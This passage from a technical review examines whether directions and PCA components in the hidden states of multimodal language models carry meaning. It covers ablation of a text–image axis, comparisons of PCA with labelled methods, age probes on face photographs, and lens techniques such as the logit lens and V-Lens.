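The researchers also ran the stricter control, with 20 random directions that each removed as much of the hidden state as the axis did. When removed at the first eight layers together, the random directions had an average selectivity of −1.9 (standard deviation 3.6), while the axis scored 15.2. In other runs of that intervention the axis scored between 20 and 32, so the size of its effect is uncertain, but it is clearly larger than that of the random directions.

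It is less clear whether Chameleon-7B lost an ability to reason about space. Navigate is a yes-or-no task, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 42.0% before the intervention and 14.4% after it, but a model that had only lost track of the route should score close to 50%. According to the paper, some of the changes on such tasks come from shifts in how the model answers. For example, the intervention raised accuracy by 24.7 points on "web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth, which the model had often left unanswered before.

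An attempt to reverse the damage also gave an ambiguous result. After removing the axis at layer 5, the researchers added it back at layer 6 and recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost in that run. But adding random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are more convincing. In a perspective-taking task with four options, the model had to work out how a scene would look from another position. Removing the axis lowered accuracy on hard problems from 68.7% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, though the model still gave complete answers almost every time. Removing any one of five random directions changed the score by no more than 4 points. Accuracy in recalling the colours and materials of described objects fell only from 100% to 96%, which is evidence against general damage. However, the researchers used only the Chameleon models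 for the control that matches the amount removed.

The axis carries more than spatial information. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at tracking repainted objects, a task with no spatial element, also fell from 96% to 44% after twelve changes of colour. In Qwen3-VL-32B, recall of colours and materials fell from 100% to 29%. On the navigate task, the same model gained 39 points in one run and lost 13 in another. This is why the researchers call the reasoning "vision-shaped" rather than "spatial", and they don't claim that the models form anything like a mental image.

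### What the removal means for PC1

BAGEL allows a direct comparison with PCA because it handles images in two ways. One path encodes images so that the model can answer questions about them, and the other so that it can generate them. Both feed the same language model, and each has its own text–image axis. The researchers also fitted PCA to the differences between the text average and the image average in each example. PCA is usually fitted to pooled vectors instead, so the PC1 in the table is not exactly the PC1 of a typical plot.

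| Model and path | Cosine between the axis and PC1 | Selectivity of removing the axis |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, image understanding | 0.94 | −10.9, not significant |
| BAGEL, image generation | 0.42 | +16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | about 0.999 | +77.7 |

Removing the axis selectively harms spatial reasoning in BAGEL's generation path, where the axis is about 65 degrees from PC1, but not in the understanding path, where it is only about 20 degrees from PC1. Removing PC1 itself in the generation path hurt the control tasks more than the spatial ones.

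An important direction can lie close to PC1. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, the axis nearly coincides with PC1, and removing it has the largest selective effect of the three. The angle to PC1 therefore doesn't predict what removing a direction will do.

A simple approximation explains why. If g is the direction in which a small change to the state most increases the score of an answer, removing v changes that score by roughly

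−(hᵀv)(gᵀv)

PCA measures how much hᵀv varies between inputs, but it doesn't take g into account. Suppose the states have a standard deviation of 10 along PC1 and 1 along PC7, and the answer's sensitivity gᵀv is 0.01 for PC1 and 2 for PC7. Then the typical effect on the score is 0.1 for PC1 and 2 for PC7, so PC7 has 20 times the effect of PC1 despite having a hundredth of the variance.

The contrast between BAGEL's two paths is also less secure than the table suggests. In the generation path, the axis accounts for 47–58% of the states' squared length, but only 0.4–3.2% once the researchers subtract the average state. Removing the axis therefore mostly shifts every state by the same vector. BAGEL's main intervention used a = 0.5, which removes a vector about 35% as long as the state. A random direction removes less than 1%, so the finding that none of 22 random directions matched the effect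 is weak evidence. The intervention also did broad damage, in one run lowering navigate from 58.0% to 3.6% and the average on control tasks from 77.6% to 44.0%. Ablating towards the average, and comparing the result with random changes of equal size, would show how much of the selectivity remains.

### A null result that depended on the axis

For Chameleon-30B, the researchers first tried seven methods that did not pass an actual image through the model. For example, they used the token table or sequences of random image tokens. None of the methods had a selective effect, so the researchers concluded that the larger model kept spatial reasoning separate from the difference between text and images.

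They later passed 50 photographs through the model's own image tokenizer, placed them in complete prompts with text, and computed the axis from the resulting hidden states. Removing this axis at layers 12–23 lowered the navigate score from 57.6% to 24.0%, while the logical expressions score barely changed, from 55.6% to 55.2%. Selectivity was 33.2 with photographs and 12.0 with random pixels. The new axis was almost perpendicular to the one from the token table, and the team withdrew its earlier conclusion.

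The researchers tried many methods, which made them more likely to find an effect by chance, and they compared this effect with those of only three random directions. But the change on navigate is large, and an axis from real prompts is the most natural one to test. The case is also a warning about plots, because random image tokens may separate cleanly from text along a direction that has no effect on the model's answers.

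One of the other attempts shows how selectivity can mislead. The researchers removed the difference between the average states for navigate and for the logical expressions, then tested five other tasks. Selectivity was 6.3, and the lower end of its confidence interval was just above zero. It was positive because the two control tasks improved by 2.4 and 9.6 points, while none of the three spatial tasks changed by more than 1.2 points.

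### Whether training on images changes how a model handles text

In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line in random order, and asked models how many of each shape a program draws. The task is fairly easy with the finished picture, but a model given only the code has to work out which lines join and at what angles.

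Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did about as well on the code as the text models from which they were built. All of these models did far worse with the code than the multimodal models did with the picture, and letting them write out their reasoning did not close the gap.

Singh and colleagues also looked for visual information in the hidden states. At each layer, they averaged the states over the code and trained linear probes to predict the number of each shape. They also trained linear maps to match the averages with vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. As a control, they repeated everything with a language model with random weights. Probes did much better on the trained models than on the random one, but about equally well on the multimodal and text models. The probes could have missed a difference because averaging may have discarded information about which lines belong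 together, a problem that doesn't affect the comparison of answers.

An experiment with two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL tested whether the model could get better at counting shapes from code. One copy received the picture, and the other was trained to produce the same hidden states from the code alone, at the position just before the answer. Neither the task nor the number of shapes was given during this training. The trained copy became better at counting shapes from code, even in programs with up to eight shapes, though it had trained on at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. The improvement shows that text training had not already taught the model everything it could learn from pictures.

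The two studies' measurements are mostly compatible. Singh and colleagues asked whether training on images improves a model's text representations. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* measures what happens when a direction is removed. A model can depend on a direction it already had as a text model without being better than that text model.

Results from the Qwen family support this explanation. Removing the axis found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B still reduced performance more on spatial tasks than on control tasks, with a selectivity of 18.5. With Qwen3, selectivity was about 34 in the text model and 30 in the multimodal one, though the text model also lost about 5 points on every task. These results are good evidence that the text models already used the direction, but weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that training on images strengthened it. Luo and colleagues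 also found that much is preserved when vision is added, with states copied from the original text models working at least as well on pictures as states from the multimodal models themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether training on images can create such a dependence. The evidence that it can is that Chameleon-7B's axis had almost no effect in the text model LLaMA-7B. But Luo and colleagues group Chameleon with models trained from scratch on text and images together. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same directions for the same things, so Chameleon's axis would be little better than a random direction in LLaMA, and the comparison can't show what LLaMA would have learned from images.

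A direct test would remove the direction from both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5 while they count shapes from code. The programs would have to be simple enough for both models to succeed often, because otherwise their accuracy could not fall much. If the multimodal model lost much more accuracy than the text model, training on images would have increased its dependence on the direction, even though the two models started with the same accuracy.

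## What a position in the plot can and cannot say about meaning

Even if a direction changes a model's answers, that effect alone does not show what the direction represents. The text–image axis, for example, affected more than spatial reasoning. Names for principal components are even harder to justify, because PCA does not use labels. The researcher adds them afterwards by choosing how to colour the points.

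### Why a component has no name of its own

Suppose a plot shows four route problems, each about 60 tokens long, near 5 on PC1, and four sums, each about 15 tokens long, near −5. Colouring the dots by problem type or by length gives the same two groups, so "spatial reasoning" and "length" fit PC1 equally well. Projecting a short route problem onto the same axis would show which label is right, while adding more long route problems and short sums would not. The short route problem should land near 5 if PC1 follows type and near −5 if PC1 follows length. If it lands near 0, PC1 is a mixture of the two.

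Mixtures arise easily because principal components have to be perpendicular to one another and a model's features don't. Suppose pictures vary independently in brightness (x) and crowding (y), each with a variance of 1, and the model stores the two properties along directions 60 degrees apart. PCA then gives

PC1 = 0.87(x + y)
PC2 = 0.5(x − y)

PC1 explains 75% of the variance, but it mixes brightness and crowding, so a very bright picture with average crowding has the same position on PC1 as a very crowded picture with average brightness. PCA also ranks directions by variance, not by how much the model uses them, so a high rank doesn't make a component more meaningful.

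In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested PCA on a case with known answers. They built 28 image filters that respond to stripes and differ in stripe spacing, stripe angle, and the order of light and dark. They fitted PCA to the filters' outputs and generated pictures for points along each component. PCA recovered spacing and light–dark order but missed angle, whether they kept three components or six. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources and doesn't require perpendicular directions, recovered all three properties. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed angle because it requires its components to be perpendicular.

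They judged by eye what changed along each component. They call this step subjective and warn of confirmation bias, because people are more likely to notice the changes they expect. Anyone who looks at a scatter plot with a theory in mind runs the same risk.

### How PCA compares with other ways of finding concepts

In their November 2026 review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues describe PCA as fast and stable but conclude that it generally performs worse than simple methods that use labels. They recommend it for small studies and as a baseline.

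In an early comparison, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a method can find the part of a hidden state that holds one fact about a thing and no others. In one example, Llama2-7B receives the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace part of the hidden state for Paris with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". After the prompt "People in Paris speak", the same replacement should leave the answer as "French". The score is the average of the two success rates, in percent.

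They write that with PCA there is "no easy way to tell what information is encoded in each principal component", so they trained a classifier to choose the components for each fact.

| Method | What it learns its directions from | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole state | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Hidden states only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
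| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | The answers that should change | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The answers that should and should not change | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By this formula, leaving the hidden state alone would score about 50, because it never changes the target answer but leaves the others intact. The selected principal components therefore did worse than no intervention and no better than replacing everything. Even the best method couldn't fully separate a city's country from its language, so "country" would be too narrow a name for the direction it found.

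*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting concepts in text and of steering a model towards them, using hundreds of concepts and two Gemma 2 models. According to Barez and colleagues, PCA did worse on both tasks than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders. Part of the reason may be that the benchmark computed PC1 only from texts containing the concept, after subtracting the average of their hidden states. The subtraction removed much of what the texts had in common, so PC1 mainly captured how their tokens differed. One of the best detection methods used the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept. PCA has a better chance of finding the concept when a plot is fitted to both kinds of text.

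The choice of labels can matter as much as the directions themselves. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) retested sparse autoencoders, which had also done badly at steering, on the same benchmark. When they used supervision to select and label the features, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. So at least some of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong features or mislabeling them.

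*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating variables inside a model, similarly helps PCA by training a mask to choose which components to use. In one example, the model adds 17 and 25, which requires carrying a one. The test copies selected parts of the hidden state from a run with 30 + 47, which requires no carrying. If those parts hold the carried digit and nothing else, the answer changes from 42 to 32. For PCA, the mask is trained on such examples and selects the components to copy. Barez and colleagues report that PCA beats sparse autoencoders in some of these settings. This is not very surprising, because a full set of principal components is a rotated set of axes and loses no information. A trained selection can combine several components to capture a concept that no single one matches.

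Some concepts may not fit straight axes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, found that nonlinear methods located variables substantially better.

PCA is most likely to find a concept when that concept is the largest difference between the inputs. A researcher can arrange this by keeping everything else about the inputs as similar as possible, but then has to choose the concept before fitting PCA.

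### Faces in order of age

In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a case where position has a limited but well-supported meaning. They gave four multimodal models photographs of faces from eight age groups, from 0–2 years to 60 and over, and recorded the hidden state of the last token before the answer. In the PCA plots of Qwen3-VL-8B, the age groups are mixed in the early layers but form an arc in order of age from the middle layers on.

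The age labels existed before the plot, and the researchers tested for the age order without relying on the plot's colours. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the age group and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and the labels. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation peaked at 0.938 at layer 20 of 36. It was already 0.685 at layer 2, even though the early plots look mixed, so mixed colours don't prove that the order is absent. The figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best version of each probe using the test photographs.

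The order also depends on the prompt. The main prompt listed the possible groups and told the model to choose a broad range and then narrow it down. In a similar test with photographs from five decades, the peak correlation was 0.55–0.59 with a neutral prompt and 0.77–0.84 with a detailed one. The arc of faces therefore shows how the model arranges them when asked about age, and it may arrange them differently when asked about mood.

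The study also tested photographs of retinas graded by disease. The correlation was about 0.75 as early as layer 2 in all three models, close to the maximum of about 0.77 that is possible when 73% of the retinas are healthy and therefore tied. Yet with the neutral prompt, the correlation at the same token position did not exceed 0.365 at any layer. A model seems unlikely to grade retinas almost perfectly within two layers, so the probe may be detecting something other than disease.

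The link between the age direction and the model's answers is weak. With the detailed prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B named the right age group 62.7% of the time, while a probe on its hidden states was right 78.5% of the time. Steering the model along a probe's direction gave 67.0% accuracy. In Gemma 4, steering gave 62.3%, compared with 69.2% for the detailed prompt alone.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the output step. Only about 1% of the probe direction's squared length lies in the space spanned by the output vectors for the digits. A random direction would have about 0.2% there (8 digits divided by 4,096 dimensions), so 1% is small but not negligible. This measure also does not account for the later layers, which can transform the direction before it reaches the output.

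Li and colleagues describe their PCA plots as qualitative, not as causal proof. A fair reading is that, at this layer and with this prompt, younger faces lie towards one end of the arc. PCA tends to bend any smooth sequence, as it does with random walks, so the bend itself needs no interpretation. A component that separates middle-aged faces from both the youngest and the oldest therefore isn't necessarily a "middle age" feature.

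### Attaching words to a hidden state

Instead of choosing a label, a researcher can ask which word a hidden state is closest to. The logit lens, which the Semantic Hub study used on visual tokens, dates from a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. For a state h from an earlier layer, the score of a word w is

score(w) = norm(h) · u(w)

where norm is the model's last normalisation step and u(w) is the output vector for word w. The words with the highest scores serve as a description of the state.

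*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logit lens is biased towards finding patterns in late layers, because the output step was trained on final-layer states. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) describes two newer versions meant to correct for this. The tuned lens learns a linear map for each layer that best reproduces the model's final predictions. The Jacobian lens uses averaged derivatives to estimate how the remaining layers would change a state, then maps the result to words.

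All three versions can also mislead because the output step is built to predict the next word. After "The capital of France is", a high score for "Paris" may reflect what the model is about to write rather than what the word "is" represents. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and reversing it reverses the list of words, so a researcher should report both ends of the list.

EmbedLens, a method from Fan and colleagues, finds the words whose input embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to a hidden state. In the early and middle layers of several LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen models, it matched visual tokens to object labels better than the logit lens did.

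Fan and colleagues looked at visual tokens inside the boxes that annotators had drawn around labelled objects. Only about 2% of these tokens retrieved the object's label at the language model's input, and about 10% did from layer 7 onwards. The other tokens may still carry meaning, since part of a dog might be closer to "fur" than to "dog". But with so few matches, a researcher who picks a few convincing examples can make the method look much better than it is.

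EmbedLens returns a nearest word even when no word fits. For two groups of visual tokens that carry no information about the picture, it returned "igh" and "jav". A more natural-sounding word could have been just as meaningless. Reporting the similarity score with each word and comparing it with scores for noise images would help expose such cases.

A one-word label can also leave out information. Fan and colleagues made small pictures in which an object fits inside a single patch. The model recognised six of the objects, and for five of them it also gave the right colour and number. A label such as "bus" would have left out both properties. A single word is even less adequate for averaged states, because the average may be closest to a word that fits none of the tokens in it.

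### Turning hidden states into pictures

Wybitul and colleagues start from a word and search for an image that produces a similar hidden state. They take the state for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtract the average state for 100 other words. They then adjust a plain grey image over 600 steps so that its visual tokens point in the same direction as the result. They subtract the average for a grey image from those tokens and give more weight to the ones closest to the concept. To avoid patterns that match only because of quirks in the model, they build the picture from components at many resolutions and add random shifts and noise.

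In a test of more than 100 concepts, GPT-5 was asked to identify the pictures. At layer 1, it recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons. This suggests that text and images share some directions in much earlier layers than logit lens studies had found. The finding is compatible with a large modality gap, because the method subtracts a separate baseline from each modality.

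These figures come from questions that named the category, such as "What animal is in the image?" Random guessing among the four seasons would score 25%. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, and people would struggle with many of the pictures. Some pictures contain words describing the concept instead of the thing itself.

Success also dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20, close to the middle of Gemma's 34 layers. In a separate test at roughly these depths, the states for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to those for white noise than for photographs of either fruit. InternVL3-8B did not show the drop in success when the researchers tested it on animals. Gemma's results are a reason not to interpret a word's position in a plot of its middle layers by the images nearest to it.

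A recognisable picture is evidence that the word and some image share a direction, but it doesn't show that ordinary photographs of the concept share it too. An unrecognisable picture may only mean that the search failed.

Braun and colleagues instead have the model generate an image from a hidden state. Their method, the V-Lens, works with unified models, which can both understand and generate images. For the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", they take the hidden state at "animal" and insert it in place of the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The models answer "Africa" without mentioning an elephant, but the generated image shows one.

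The hidden state usually comes from a different layer than the one where it is inserted, so it has to be adjusted first. If x is the state minus the average at its own layer, the inserted vector is

v = μ + s · Dx / |Dx|

where μ is the average state at the insertion layer and s is the typical distance of states from that average. D rescales each dimension to match its spread at the insertion layer. None of this requires training on pictures.

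The results are clearest for words with two meanings, such as "seal" in a sentence that mentions both the animal and a wax seal. Averaged over two word orders, four models drew both meanings correctly for 12.5 to 15 of 20 words, compared with 6 to 8 by chance. Recovering an object that the text only describes was harder. In pairs of descriptions that end in the same word, the models drew both objects correctly in only 2 to 8 of 30 cases, and two of the four models were not clearly above chance.

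For questions like the one about the elephant, the V-Lens recovered the unnamed object at least two-thirds of the time in five models. The logit lens and its two variants had the object among their top ten words for at most four questions per model. However, the comparison used the insertion layer. In three of these models, that layer lies in the first third, where the logit lens is at a disadvantage. There were also only 16 questions, and each model's result includes only those it answered correctly. On a separate set of new questions, the V-Lens recovered the object 33% of the time, averaged over three models. Inserting the word without its hidden state gave 3%, so the hidden state contributed to the recovery.

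A wrong picture from the V-Lens is weak evidence that the model interpreted the text incorrectly. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", "it" refers to the sandwich. BAGEL often answered questions about such sentences correctly, but across 20 pairs of them, the V-Lens never produced a picture of the right object for both members of a pair.

Braun and colleagues also trained two models so that the V-Lens would draw the right outcome of short stories, such as brown toast after bread has been in a toaster. Show-o2's correct text answers rose from 36.3% to 49.6% after this training, but were at 34.6% after training with the wrong pictures. In HunyuanImage-3.0, correct answers rose from 40.0% to 50.8% with the right pictures and to 47.5% with the wrong ones. The pictures seem connected to the answers in Show-o2, while much of HunyuanImage-3.0's gain came from training regardless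 of whether the pictures were right. All these figures are for the stories used in training.

### What to establish before naming a region

The age plot illustrates what it takes to give a region a meaning, such as saying that one end of an axis means "young".

The researcher should write down the label, and how to measure it, before colouring the dots. Trying many labels on the same axis raises the risk of a false positive, as does trying many layers.

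If an axis tracks age, new photographs projected onto it without refitting PCA should fall in order of age. If the axis represents age itself and not just the look of faces, written descriptions such as "a boy of ten" and "a woman of seventy" should fall in the same order. The modality offset may shift all the descriptions to one side, so only their order matters for this test.

**Rival labels.** Photographs of babies are often close-ups, so the axis might follow the width of the shot. If p is position on the axis, a is age and c is the width of the shot, the partial correlation between position and age is

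r(pa·c) = (r(pa) − r(pc) r(ac)) / √((1 − r(pc)²)(1 − r(ac)²))

If the correlation is 0.6 between position and age, 0.8 between position and shot width, and 0.75 between age and shot width, the numerator of the partial correlation between position and age is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Age predicts position fairly well on its own but adds nothing once shot width is known. The formula covers only linear relationships, so collecting close-ups and wide shots of every age group is better still.

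Moving a hidden state along the axis should change the age the model reports, in the expected order. As in RAVEL, the model's answers about other attributes, such as hair colour or the number of people in the picture, should stay the same. Random changes of the same size to the hidden state serve as the baseline.

A study that meets only some of these conditions can still describe its plot accurately if it limits the claim to match.

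| Evidence | A claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Colours chosen after seeing the plot | These inputs lie close together, possibly because of age |
| Labels fixed in advance and confirmed on new photographs | Position predicts age group for photographs like these, with this prompt |
| The order also holds in text and after testing rival labels | Hidden states at this layer vary with age |
| Moving along the axis changes reported age and little else | The model uses this direction when it judges age |
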